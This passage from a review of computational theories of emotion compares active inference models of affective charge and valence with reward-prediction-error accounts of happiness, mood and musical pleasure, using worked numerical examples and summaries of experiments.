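### How the rat scores its plans

In active inference, a policy is a sequence of actions that the agent could carry out, or in plain terms a plan. The rat scores each plan by its expected free energy, G, and a lower score is better:

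G = −(expected information gain) − (expected utility)

The expected information gain is how much the rat expects to learn by following the plan. The expected utility is how well the likely results match the observations the rat prefers. It is an average of logarithms of probabilities, so it is never above zero. Suppose going left has an expected information gain of 0.5 and an expected utility of −1.5, so its G is 1. Going right has values of 0.1 and −3.1, so its G is 3.

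The precision of the rat's action model, γ, determines how strongly these scores affect its choice of plan. The action model is the part of the generative model that predicts how well each plan will work. Before the rat sees anything new, and leaving habits aside, the probability of each plan is proportional to e^(−γG). With γ = 1, the rat gives going left a probability of 88%. With γ = 3 this would be 99.8%, and with γ = 0 it would be 50%. A rat with low precision still rates going left as better, but its ratings influence its choice less and its habits influence it more.

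### One update step

Active inference treats plans as hypotheses about what the agent is doing, so an observation can count for one plan and against another. The rat starts with probabilities of 0.88 for going left and 0.12 for going right, and revises them when it observes something. Hesp and colleagues define affective charge as

affective charge = (prior probabilities − posterior probabilities) · G

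The dot means we multiply each plan's change by that plan's G and add the results. The charge is positive when probability has moved towards plans with a low G. The rat then subtracts the charge from β, which is the inverse of precision (γ = 1/β) and starts at 1.

Suppose the rat sees something that favours going left by about 20 to 1. Its probabilities become 0.993 and 0.007, so the charge is (0.88 − 0.993) × 1 + (0.12 − 0.007) × 3, or about +0.23. If the evidence instead favours going right by 20 to 1, the charge is about −1.22:

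| | Evidence for going left | Evidence for going right |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior probabilities (left, right) | 0.993, 0.007 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Affective charge | +0.23 | −1.22 |
| New β | 0.77 | 2.22 |
| New precision γ | 1.29 | 0.45 |
| Probability of going left next time, with the same G | 93% | 71% |

The full model repeats this calculation, because a new precision changes the probabilities again, but a single step is enough to show the direction.

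The bad news has a much larger effect because the rat was already fairly sure about going left, but it should also be rarer. If the rat's probabilities are accurate, evidence for going left will turn up about 84% of the time and evidence for going right about 16%, and the charges will average out to zero, as reward prediction errors do. An agent that knows what to expect will have as much negative charge as positive, however pleasant its life is.

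The affective charge also doesn't depend on how good the plans are overall. Adding 100 to the G of both plans leaves the charge unchanged, because one plan gains exactly as much probability as the other loses. A rat choosing between two terrible plans can therefore have the same charge as a rat choosing between two excellent ones.

Confidence in the action model is also different from certainty about what to do. Suppose an animal expects to go on grazing (G = 1) and rates fleeing as worse (G = 3), with the same starting probabilities as the rat. It then notices a predator, and the probability of fleeing rises to 99%. The animal is now almost certain what to do, but its affective charge is −1.74 and its precision drops to 0.36. A theory that equated valence with decisiveness would wrongly predict that the animal feels good.

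Hesp and colleagues' formula for affective charge has no term for the speed at which prediction error falls. Error could fall at an accelerating rate under every plan equally, and the charge would stay at zero. *Born to act*, a paper on desire and deferred action, describes the charge as a measure of error dynamics that is positive when prediction error falls at an accelerating rate, which makes the model sound closer to Van de Cruys's than it is.

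### From affective charge to valence

Hesp and colleagues treat affective charge as evidence about valence, not as valence itself. Their rat has a higher level with two possible states, positive and negative valence, and it uses affective charge to infer which one it is in. The higher level revises this belief at the end of each trial, and the revised belief sets the rat's starting precision for the next trial.

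Other papers often blur the difference. For example, *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* attributes to Hesp and colleagues the view that valence is the change in expected precision. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) describes the rat more carefully, as inferring its valence partly from the charge.

The charge and the valence the rat infers can have opposite signs. Suppose that after many bad trials the rat gives only a 10% probability to being in the positive state. The next trial brings a positive charge that is twice as likely in the positive state as in the negative one. This raises the probability only to 18%. If the rat expects a β of 0.5 in the positive state and 2 in the negative one, and averages them by probability, it will start the next trial with a precision (1/β) of 0.58 instead of 0.54, so it will be nearly as hesitant as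 before.

This gives the rat something like a mood that depends on its experience, whereas mood in Joffily and Coricelli's slot-machine agent was a constant. It also helps with the problem of the pessimist, whose low expectations should make pleasant surprises common. A rat that starts with a precision of 0.45 gets a charge of +0.54 from the same good news that gave the more confident rat +0.23. But if the rat is nearly sure it is in the negative state, even this larger charge may barely change its inferred valence. Similarly, a depressed person could register that something went better than planned without feeling much better.

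In his bachelor's thesis, *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition*, Bauermeister (2022) built a similar valence level into an agent that could look in a mirror, at a wall or at a video of someone else's face. In one run the agent looked in the mirror, unexpectedly saw itself frowning, and became less confident that its valence was positive. Bauermeister also made the agent's actual mood depend on this estimate. The agent became happy when its estimated probability of positive valence passed 70% and sad when it fell below 30%, so an agent that underestimated its mood could make the estimate come true. He chose these thresholds arbitrarily.

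The simulated rat represents its inferred valence state and uses it to plan, but a navigation program could represent and use the reliability of its routes in the same way without feeling anything.

### The rat in the maze

Hesp and colleagues tested the model in a simulated T-maze with food in one arm and a shock in the other. For the first 32 of 64 trials, the food stayed in the same arm, and the rat took more risks as its valence became more positive. The food then moved to the other arm.

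The full rat's valence then became negative, and it explored more cautiously. It coped better with the change than Hesp and colleagues' lesioned rat, which lacked the higher level.

The rat's inferred valence could explain the difference. A shock suggests that the rat's plans have stopped working, so it assigns them less precision and becomes more cautious. The lesioned rat may keep trusting plans that no longer fit. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* attributes the improvement to valence states in this way.

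However, the lesion also removed the higher level's context states, which represent where the food currently is and carry over from one trial to the next. If a rat knows the food can be in either arm and gets a shock where the food used to be, it has good reason to infer that the food has moved. It could then change its strategy without estimating its own valence. The comparison shows that the higher level as a whole helps, but not how much valence contributes. Finding out would require simulating a rat with context states but no valence states, and preferably another with valence states but no context states.

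### Keeping the beliefs and removing the confidence

A later simulation separates confidence from beliefs more cleanly. In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, Shah and Pashea (2026) had an agent repeatedly invest money with four partners. The agent started each round with 10 units and could invest up to 5. If it invested all 5, it ended with 12.5 when the partner cooperated and 5 when the partner defected. It kept a separate model of each partner and an estimate of how far to trust each model.

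Shah and Pashea also gave affective charge a new definition:

affective charge = α × ln(p / 0.5)

Here p is the probability the agent had given to the partner's actual response, and α sets how strongly the result counts. With α = 1, an agent that was 90% sure a partner would cheat gets a charge of +0.59 when the partner cheats, even if it loses its whole investment. Unlike Hesp and colleagues' charge, which includes the agent's preferences through G, this one depends only on whether the agent predicted correctly. Shah and Pashea say they are modelling confidence in a partner model, not felt valence.

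The agent's precision for a partner correlated at −0.66 with how surprising that partner's responses were, but at only 0.09 with how much the agent earned.

Shah and Pashea made a comparison that the T-maze simulation lacked. They built a version of the agent that updated its confidence as usual but didn't use it when choosing. This version kept the same kind of partner models, so the comparison isolated the effect of using confidence. They found that using confidence mainly made the agent commit more firmly to its choices. It did little to improve the agent's beliefs about its partners, and firmer commitment didn't necessarily bring higher rewards.

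When a reliable partner suddenly turned hostile, the agent's accumulated confidence could keep influencing its choices after the relationship had changed. The full rat, by contrast, performed better after the food moved, which suggested that tracking one's own confidence helps when circumstances change. The tasks and the definitions of charge differ, so the results don't contradict each other. But they make it riskier to credit the rat's performance to valence, because an estimate that accumulates over many good trials can delay a change of strategy as easily as it can prompt one.

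### Better than expected, with no plans to compare

*Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion*, by Candice Pattisapu and colleagues, uses neither a higher level nor a comparison of plans. It defines valence as

valence = utility of what the agent observes − expected utility

The utility of an observation is the logarithm of its probability under the agent's preferences. Suppose someone is looking for her wallet, and her preferences give finding it a probability of 0.9 and not finding it 0.1. The utilities are then about −0.11 and −2.30. When she opens a drawer, her valence depends on how likely she thought it was that the wallet would be there:

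| Her estimate that the wallet is in the drawer | She finds it | She doesn't find it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.11 | −2.09 |
| 10% | +1.98 | −0.22 |

This is a reward prediction error with utility in place of reward.

Pattisapu and colleagues' formula differs most from affective charge when a person can't do anything about an outcome. Someone watching the last minute of a football match on television, for example, can't affect the score. If her team concedes a goal, the formula gives her a negative valence. But if her only plan is to keep watching, that plan has a probability of 1 both before and after the goal, so her affective charge is zero. A defender of affective charge could say that the goal ruins her other plans, such as going out to celebrate. That may be true of some fans, but it seems an odd explanation of why the goal itself hurts.

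Pattisapu and colleagues also model arousal, which is how alert or agitated an agent is. They equate it with the agent's uncertainty about the hidden state of the world, here the object's location. Valence and arousal together give a position on a circle of emotions. Anger, for example, is negative valence with high arousal, and relaxation is positive valence with low arousal.

They simulated an agent that searched a set of connected locations for a lost object. An agent that was confidently wrong about the location began calm, became angry when the object wasn't there, and was relaxed once it found the object. An agent that knew the right location stayed calm throughout. In two other simulations, the object wasn't in any of the locations. An agent that allowed for this possibility went from alert to calm. One that was certain the object was in one of them became angry and then alternated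 between anger and depression.

These sequences make sense, and the last one shows how a false assumption can prolong distress. But the simulated agent doesn't use its valence for anything, whereas the rat's valence affects its behaviour. Pattisapu and colleagues just calculate the agent's emotions from its beliefs and preferences and record them.

### A driver who looks ahead

People often feel better or worse before anything has happened, because their prospects have changed. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) extends Pattisapu and colleagues' definition to cover this. Its simulated driver constantly predicts the next few seconds. Valence is the value of the future the driver predicts under its current plan, minus the average value that its last five plans predicted for the same stretch of time. The result resembles a temporal-difference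 error.

They ran 128 simulations of each of two situations. In one, another car approached in the opposite lane at 40 miles per hour, and in half the runs it swerved into the driver's path. The driver's valence became negative as the collision grew more likely, and recovered as the driver became sure of having avoided it. In the other situation, a car approached an intersection where it had to give way. The driver's valence stayed neutral if that car braked as the rules required, and became negative if it kept going.

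Schumann and colleagues report that these patterns agree with what other researchers have found in similar situations. Some details fit less well. When the oncoming car simply stayed in its lane, the driver's valence became positive, because the car had behaved better than the driver feared. Experienced drivers mostly don't feel this relief with every passing car, though a nervous learner may.

Schumann and colleagues had to change the definition of arousal. Drivers can judge the position of a nearby car more precisely than that of a distant one, so if arousal were uncertainty about position, a car about to hit them would agitate them less than one far down the road. The researchers instead defined arousal as uncertainty about whether there will be a collision. This works much better, but it oddly implies that a driver who knew she was about to crash would have no arousal, because uncertainty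 is greatest when the probability of a crash is 50% and disappears when the crash is certain.

As in the search task, valence doesn't influence what the agent does. The driver chooses its plans by expected free energy and reconsiders them when enough surprise has accumulated.

*Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* (2025) proposes another formula, in which valence depends on errors in a person's model of herself, on how relevant the situation is to her, and on her earlier valence. The last term has some of the same effect as the rat's higher level, since it allows a bad morning to affect the afternoon.

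### Comparison with human data

Hesp and colleagues described their simulation as a first step and proposed fitting the model to people's behaviour and brain responses next. Three years later, Krupnik (2024), in *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like*, noted that the process had been tested only in simulation and that its neural mechanism was unclear. The mirror, trust-game, search and driving models are simulations too. Earlier work linked updates similar to affective charge to bursts of dopamine, but these bursts are not a direct measure of how someone feels.

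Some studies have fitted active inference models to human choices. In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, 25 people repeatedly chose between two options while researchers recorded their brain activity. Active inference explained their choices better than reinforcement-learning models did. This supports the idea that people weigh information as well as reward, both of which are part of expected free energy, but it isn't evidence about whether their feelings followed affective charge.

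Pattisapu and colleagues' definitions are easier to compare with existing data. If valence were only utility minus expected utility, a gamble's expected value should not affect it further once we know the prediction error. *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making* found that it does, as the weights quoted earlier show. In the same study's model of arousal ratings, the weights were 0.06 for uncertainty, 0.16 for the size of the prediction error in either direction, and 0.21 for expected value. Uncertainty raised arousal, but explained only part of it. The test is indirect because the study measured the uncertainty of a gamble, not uncertainty about a hidden state.

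*Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* likewise found that rewards, prediction errors and comparisons with what might have happened all contribute to how people feel. A definition based only on prediction error leaves out rewards and these comparisons. Affective charge may partly capture the comparisons, since it depends on how evidence shifts probability between plans, but the study did not test affective charge.

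Krupnik suggests looking for the mechanism in fatigue and depression. In his model, the part of the brain that regulates the body passes affective charge to a higher part, where it changes self-efficacy, a person's confidence that she can achieve her goals. When someone runs for a bus, she uses energy and her body moves away from its expected state, and she may begin to doubt that she can keep going. If Krupnik is right, her doubt should follow changes in her affective charge, not just how tired her muscles are. To test this, researchers would need to measure affective charge and muscle fatigue separately.

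## Reward prediction errors and reported happiness in gambling tasks

In a gambling experiment, researchers can calculate what a person should expect without relying on how that person feels. If they offer someone an even chance of £3 or nothing, the expected value is £1.50. They can then calculate the reward prediction error and compare it with how happy the person reports being. Most tests of these theories have difficulty with this separation. The reference rate in Carver and Scheier's model, for example, is hard to measure independently of the feelings it is supposed to explain.

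### The happiness equation

In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) gave 26 people £20 each and had them make 150 choices in a brain scanner. Each choice was between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, participants moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100.

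Participants finished with an average of £28.51, but they were no happier than at the start. Their average rating was 60 at the beginning and 54 at the end, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers predicted each rating with this equation:

happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Here t is the current trial, and each sum runs over all trials j up to t. CR is the certain reward, if the participant chose it. If she gambled, EV is the gamble's expected value and RPE is the outcome minus EV. Terms for the option she didn't choose are zero. The constant w₀ is her baseline happiness, the other weights set how strongly each term affects her happiness, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the effects fade. The average γ was 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of a pound won just now.

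Suppose a player has a baseline of 50 and a γ of 0.6. Her happiness changes by 4 points for each pound of certain reward or expected value, and by 8 points for each pound of prediction error:

| Trial | Immediate effect | Happiness | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Takes a certain £1 | 4 × 1 = +4 | 54 | £1 |
| 2. Gambles on £3 or nothing, and wins | 4 × 1.5 + 8 × 1.5 = +18 | 50 + 0.6 × 4 + 18 = 70.4 | £4 |
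| 3. Gambles on winning or losing £2, and loses | 4 × 0 − 8 × 2 = −16 | 50 + 0.36 × 4 + 0.6 × 18 − 16 = 46.2 | £2 |

She ends up £2 richer than she started, but less happy.

Rutledge and colleagues found that all three weights were positive on average, with a larger weight for prediction error than for expected value. The equation explained 47% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings. It implies that expectations have two opposite effects on happiness. With the weights above, each pound of expected value adds 4 points, but it also reduces the prediction error by a pound, which subtracts 8. An outcome of £0 therefore lowers the player's happiness by 4 points if she could have won £2, and raises it by 4 if she could have lost £2.

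The researchers apply this to air travel. If an airline announces a 50% chance of a six-hour delay and then a definite delay of one hour, their model implies that the average passenger will feel better overall. If each hour counts as a loss of £1, the weights above give 4 × (−3) + 8 × 2 = +4. Yet few passengers would probably be happier than if the plane had left on time. The researchers estimated the equation from small sums in a game, and it may not apply as well to a missed connection.

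They ran two more laboratory experiments. One kept the running total on the screen for 22 participants, to test whether people were rating their success in the game rather than their happiness. The pattern was the same. The other hid the results of half the gambles from 21 participants. Choosing a gamble with a higher expected value made them happier even if they never learned the result, so expectations affect happiness even without an outcome to compare them with. In this experiment, the equation explained 43% of the variation for the median participant, while a version that replaced prediction errors with gambling winnings explained 39%. Much of the equation's success therefore comes from the unsurprising fact that people are happier when they win money. Many people took part in more than one of the three laboratory experiments, which had only 37 different participants in total.

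The researchers then put a shorter version of the game in a smartphone app, where 18,420 unpaid people played for points. They divided the players into 92 groups, and all three weights were positive in every group. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues repeated the original study with a preregistered analysis plan in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021). FORRT's entry on *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists the repeat study as a success that mostly confirmed the original results.

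### Surprise, winning and other people's luck

If surprise itself feels bad, it should reduce the pleasure of an unexpected win. *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making* tested the effects of both the signed prediction error and its absolute size by having 101 people rate how pleasant they felt after each of 50 gambles. The estimated weights were 0.49 for the signed error, as quoted earlier, and −0.04 for its absolute size. An error of +1 therefore raised valence by 0.45, and an error of −1 lowered it by 0.53. This difference could mean that surprise is slightly unpleasant, or that bad surprises affect people slightly more than good ones. In either case, the weight for the signed error was about 12 times as large as the weight for its absolute size. This is a problem for any theory that ties pleasure to accurate prediction alone, unless the theory counts money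 among the things that people predict for themselves.

Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, asked whether the size of a prize affects happiness when it is irrelevant to learning. Their 75 participants bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed each car's prize, which changed at random, but participants had to learn from experience which car won more often. If a player gives her car an 80% chance of winning and it wins, her reward prediction error is +2 for a 10-point prize and +8 for a 40-point prize. Her probability prediction error, calculated with a win as 1 and a loss as 0, is +0.2 in both cases.

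Happiness followed the probability error more closely than the reward error. When the odds stayed the same throughout, the probability error explained 50% of the variation in ratings, and the reward error explained 38%. Blain and Rutledge conclude that happiness depends on what people need to learn, since a random prize doesn't help them work out which car is faster.

But people may simply enjoy winning. A model that included only recent wins and losses explained 57% of the variation, almost the same as the 58% explained by Blain and Rutledge's preferred model, which combined the probability error with the estimated chance of winning. When the odds switched every 20 races, the simpler model explained 63% and the preferred model 62%. The experiment also doesn't support Schmidhuber's view that learning itself is pleasant. Under the usual learning rule, an unexpected loss by the same car (an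 error of −0.8) would change the player's estimate four times as much as the win did, but participants were much less happy after losing.

*Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (2026) reports two studies in which participants' happiness rose with their own rewards and, more weakly, with their partner's. Their own rewards explained 16% and 20% of the variation in happiness in the two studies, and their partner's explained 5% and 6%. Researchers could include the partner's winnings among a person's own rewards in a prediction-error theory, but they would need to specify in advance how much those winnings count.

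### When is a prediction error a rate of progress?

*Dissecting the links between reward and loss, decision-making, and self-reported affect* (Neville, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) reports the results most relevant to theories of rate. In the experiment, 39 students watched moving dots and decided whether to hold down a key. Holding it brought a reward if the dots moved one way and a loss if they moved the other, while letting go brought neither. The stakes rose and fell over 180 trials, and the students reported their mood every ten trials.

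Students felt better when their recent prediction errors were more positive, and when the latest trial had offered a higher reward or carried a smaller potential loss. Their average earning rate, a running average of recent outcomes, did not significantly predict how they felt (p = 0.106). If progress is money gained per trial, this average is the rate of progress, and the prediction error is closer to the rate relative to expectation. The results fit a theory that compares progress with expectation better than one in which any progress feels good, because under the second theory we would expect the average earning rate to matter.

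A sample of 39 students may have been too small to detect an effect of the plain rate, so the result doesn't rule one out. Neville and colleagues suggest that the level of reward may affect longer-lasting moods, even if it doesn't affect feelings over a few minutes. They measured the rate of earning money, not the rate at which free energy or errors of perception fall, so the result is compatible with Joffily and Coricelli's theory.

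In a series of separate gambles, the outcome of one doesn't affect what later ones are worth, so the reward prediction error is the change in how much the player can expect to take home. An unusually good offer also raises that amount before she knows the outcome, which may be why expected value has its own positive weight in the happiness equation.

But a change in prospects isn't always progress. An investor who expects to lose £100 but loses only £60 has a prediction error of +40 even though she is poorer, and an employee who receives her usual salary has an error of zero even though she now has more money. A gambler's errors also don't depend on time, unlike the cyclist's. Winning £3 after six seconds produces the same error as winning it after a minute, if the player doesn't mind waiting.

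### Mood as averaged surprise

The effect of a gamble on happiness mostly disappears within ten trials, but moods can last for days. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that mood reflects whether life has recently been going better or worse than expected, whatever the source of the surprises. *Navigating Uncertainty* gives the rule that Eldar and Yael Niv used in an earlier model:

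new mood = old mood + η × (prediction error − old mood)

where η sets how fast mood changes. With an η of 0.2, three errors of +1 in a row would raise mood from 0 to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.49, ignoring a further step that keeps it between −1 and 1. Apart from that step, the rule has the same form as the prediction-error part of the happiness equation, with γ equal to 1 − η.

Eldar and colleagues think mood helps animals learn when rewards from different sources change together. Suppose good weather makes all the trees in a forest bear more fruit. After several pleasant surprises, an animal's mood improves, and it perceives each new fruit as better than it is. It therefore raises its expectations of the other trees faster than it would if it learned about each tree separately.

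Some evidence suggests that mood changes how people value rewards. In an experiment that Eldar and colleagues describe, people played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played another set with similar odds. Among people who described themselves as emotionally unstable, those who had won later preferred the second set of machines, and those who had lost preferred the first.

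Averaged prediction errors can measure how fast rewards are improving only if expectations lag behind. Suppose a tree bears one more fruit each day, and an animal moves its expectation one fifth of the way towards each day's crop. Its error will settle at +5. If the crop grew by two a day, the error would settle at +10, so the animal's mood would reflect the speed of improvement. But if the animal learned the trend and correctly predicted each day's crop, its error would be zero even though the crop was still growing.

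Eldar and colleagues point out that mood can also stay low when nothing is getting worse, if someone learns less from bad surprises than from good ones. Suppose outcomes of +1 and −1 are equally likely, and a person moves her expectation by 20% of each good surprise but only 10% of each bad one. Her expectation settles at about +0.33. The average outcome is 0, so she continues to be disappointed by about 0.33 on average. Theories that link good mood to falling free energy have more trouble explaining lasting low mood, because free energy can't rise forever.

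*How mood tunes prediction* nevertheless translates Eldar and colleagues' idea into those terms, treating mood as the overall momentum or expected direction of change in error. The translation depends on treating rewards as sensations that the agent expects, so the poor person's winning lottery ticket is a problem for it, as it is for active inference.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more limited. Blain and Rutledge cite a study by William Villano and colleagues (2020) in which prediction errors about exam results influenced students' emotions in everyday life. An exam result can change what a student expects from the next few years. In *Decodability of Reward Learning Signals Predicts Mood Fluctuations*, mood improved more over the next 4 and 24 hours when prediction errors had been easier to detect in people's brain activity during a learning task. This links mood to how strongly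 the brain responds to prediction errors, but doesn't show that better-than-expected results caused the improvement.

### Sensitivity and baseline

*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the happiness equation to study depression and anxiety. The researchers had 1,026 volunteers and 116 patients with affective disorders play a gambling game, and added a term to the equation for gradual mood drift. The extended equation explained 64% to 69% of the variation in the volunteers' ratings, depending on the sample, and 47% in the patients'.

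Depression and anxiety often occur together, so Wang and colleagues used questionnaires to separate the symptoms specific to each from those they share. People with more depression-specific symptoms reacted less to prediction errors, among both volunteers and patients, though the correlation was modest (−0.22 in the patients). Anxiety-specific symptoms were associated with stronger reactions in the volunteers as a whole, but the effect was weak and didn't appear in the patients. The result for depression may help explain why pleasant surprises don't make pessimists much happier.

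The distress common to depression and anxiety was associated with a lower baseline, w₀, which the equation includes but doesn't explain. Prediction errors may therefore explain why someone's mood rises and falls during a game, but not why she is generally less happy than another player.

### Wanting, liking and dopamine

Some dopamine neurons behave much like a temporal-difference error. They become more active when an outcome is better than expected and less active when it is worse. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the motivation to pursue it, and argue that dopamine is mainly responsible for wanting rather than liking. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain stop seeking food, but they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths.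 If learning and pursuit can occur without liking, a positive error is weak evidence that an artificial agent is happy, although some researchers have used that label.

In Rutledge and colleagues' brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, which receives dopamine, increased with guaranteed rewards, expected values and prediction errors, and it predicted later happiness ratings. But a statistical test did not show that this activity accounted for the effect of the gambles on happiness. At the moment people were asked how happy they were, their ratings correlated with activity in the right anterior insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body, but not with activity in the striatum. The researchers suggest that the striatum might play a clearer role in tasks where people have to learn from their errors.

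In 2015, Rutledge and other colleagues came closer to testing causation by raising people's dopamine levels with L-DOPA during a gambling task. Blain and Rutledge report that the drug made people about as happy after small rewards as after larger ones. Past prediction errors also influenced happiness in the 2015 study, but the drug changed only the response to rewards. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* instead describes the drug as amplifying the effect of prediction errors. Blain and Rutledge's narrower description is probably more reliable, since Rutledge worked on the drug study.

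This is some evidence against the view that dopamine affects only wanting and learning. But if the dopamine error signal were itself pleasure, we might expect the drug to strengthen the response to prediction errors generally. Rutledge and colleagues also cite a study in which L-DOPA had no effect on the overall mood of healthy volunteers. The drug may be too imprecise in its timing to settle the question, because it raises dopamine levels for hours while an error signal lasts a fraction of a second. A happiness rating may also combine liking with wanting, since a player who has just won may be eager for the next gamble.

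The behavioural experiments give another reason to separate feeling from learning and choice. In Neville and colleagues' study, prediction errors affected how students felt but not how they chose. Students played more cautiously when they had been earning well, but their average earning rate didn't affect how they felt. In Blain and Rutledge's races, people learned about three times as fast when the odds kept switching, but their happiness became slightly less sensitive to prediction errors. People who learned faster weren't more emotionally sensitive to errors either. If one signal drives both learning and happiness, its effect on learning must be able to change without a similar change in its effect on happiness.

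## Pleasure in music, insight and easy perception

Music, puzzles and simple pictures let researchers study how prediction affects pleasure with less interference from other rewards, such as the money at stake in gambling. In all three, pleasure could depend on how large the prediction error is, how fast it falls, or how much people learn. Few experiments separate these possibilities.

### Surprising chords

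In 1960, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that people like moderately complex things best, so a graph of liking against complexity looks like an inverted U. *Context changes judgments of liking and predictability for melodies* cites numerous studies in which pleasure peaked at moderate predictability, but the overall support is weaker than those studies suggest. *Relationships Between Surprise, Liking, and Error Perception in Musical Listening* (Korkor, Noreika and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 57 studies of complexity or familiarity, of which 15 strongly supported the full curve. Another 35 found that liking only rose or only fell, which fits one side of the curve but fits a straight line just as well.

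Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure*, divided predictability into surprise and uncertainty. They trained a computer model on 80,000 chords from US pop songs to assign a probability to each possible next chord. The less probable a chord is, the greater its surprise, which is measured in bits. Uncertainty is the average surprise of all the possible next chords, weighted by their probabilities.

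Suppose that at one point in a song, one chord has a probability of 40% and six others have 10% each. The uncertainty is about 2.5 bits, but if the most likely chord comes, the surprise is only 1.3 bits. At another point, one chord has a probability of 90% and another has 10%. The uncertainty is about 0.5 bits, but if the unlikely chord comes, the surprise is 3.3 bits.

Cheung and colleagues had 39 adults listen to 30 chord progressions from pop songs, without the melodies or lyrics, and move a slider to show how pleasant they found each chord. They report that people enjoyed fairly predictable chords in uncertain passages and surprising chords in predictable ones.

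No simple theory of error predicts that both chords are pleasant. The first chord is 1.2 bits less surprising than the listener expected, and the second is 2.9 bits more surprising. Only the first should be pleasant if low error, or error below the expected level, feels good, and only the second if surprise feels good.

A later analysis of the same ratings makes the pleasant surprise look less secure. In *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* (2023), Cheung and colleagues estimated effects that give, leaving out influences such as dissonance,

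pleasantness = −0.32 × surprise − 0.14 × uncertainty − 0.12 × surprise × uncertainty

where each quantity is in standard deviations from its average. For chords one standard deviation above or below average, this gives:

| | Low surprise | High surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | +0.34 | −0.06 |
| High uncertainty | +0.30 | −0.58 |

The most pleasant chord here is a predictable one in a predictable passage. Surprise reduces pleasantness much less when the listener was confident, but by this equation it increases pleasantness only if uncertainty is at least about 2.7 standard deviations below average. An equation of this form could miss a few well-placed surprises that listeners find especially pleasant. Still, the ratings are at least as good evidence that pleasantness depends on the level of error as they are that listeners like surprise.

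The 2023 analysis included a second kind of surprise, based on how different a chord sounds from the ones just before it. This kind made chords more pleasant (+0.19). A listener can apparently enjoy a new sound and dislike an unlikely harmony in the same chord, so a theory that ties valence to prediction error has to specify which predictions matter.

*Predictability and Uncertainty in the Pleasure of Music* (Gold, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) used a similar computer model to study melodies. The 43 participants liked melodies of intermediate surprise and uncertainty best, and preferred more predictable melodies when the context was more uncertain. A second study with 27 people had the same results. In *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, 24 people listened to 50 excerpts from real music, and how much they liked each one again depended on uncertainty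 and surprise together.

Gold and colleagues suggest that moderately complex music is pleasant because it offers the most to learn, but they measured liking and complexity, not learning. Their second study tests this idea indirectly, because participants heard each melody seven times. Liking fell with repetition, as we would expect if there was less left to learn each time. But listeners should also have run out of things to learn from the simple melodies first and come to prefer more complex ones. Instead, their preference for intermediate complexity changed little, perhaps because seven hearings were too few to shift it.

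Korkor and colleagues expected liking to follow an inverted U as notes became less predictable, but they didn't find one. They replaced one note in short melodies in a familiar Western style with others that ranged from very predictable to very unlikely. In the first of three experiments, 182 participants became familiar with the melodies, then heard the altered versions and rated how much they liked them. Across the experiments, people strongly preferred the most predictable versions. They often heard the least predictable notes as mistakes, although they were more forgiving in jazz than in classical melodies.

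This result most directly supports the account based on the level of error. It may not apply to surprises a composer intended, because a composer can prepare for an unusual note and follow it with something that makes sense of it, while a computer that replaces a single note does neither.

### When does the pleasure come?

Even if people enjoy a surprising chord, this isn't yet evidence that they enjoy reducing error, because error rises when the chord arrives. The pleasure might come from the surprise itself, from making sense of the chord a moment later, from learning something about the song, or from finding the chord more beautiful than expected.

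A better test would need to distinguish between several theories of pleasure. Suppose three chords in a row have surprises of 0.5, 4 and 0.5 bits. If pleasure depends on the level of error, the first and third chords should be equally pleasant and the second unpleasant. If it depends on how fast error falls, the third should be more pleasant than the first, because error has just fallen by 3.5 bits. If people enjoy surprise itself, the second should be the most pleasant. We can't derive a definite prediction from a learning theory without knowing whether the listener will predict the second chord better next time.

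Experimenters could play the same surprising chord in the same song, followed sometimes by a chord that resolves it and sometimes by another surprise. They would need to record listeners' pleasure continuously and check afterwards whether their predictions had improved. They would also need to estimate how quickly each listener expected the tension to resolve, because Van de Cruys's theory compares how fast error falls with how fast it was expected to fall.

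Timing the pleasure would be difficult. Cheung and colleagues played each chord for 2.4 seconds and ignored the first second of ratings to give people time to move the slider. A listener might make sense of a surprising chord within that second and then rate her relief, which would look like enjoyment of the surprise. Faster bodily measures, such as pupil width, can be hard to interpret. *Music predictability and liking enhance pupil dilation and promote motor learning* links wider pupils to predictable and well-liked music, whereas research on insight often treats them as a sign of surprise.

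Compression progress also can't easily explain why people replay songs they know by heart, since someone who has heard a song a hundred times has little left to learn from it. Korkor and colleagues describe evidence that general expectations about a musical style tend to override memories of a particular piece. An unusual chord might therefore keep surprising part of the listener's brain even though she knows it is coming. Error could then rise and fall at every hearing without her learning anything, which would favour error reduction over learning progress as an explanation of her enjoyment.

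### Dopamine and better music than expected

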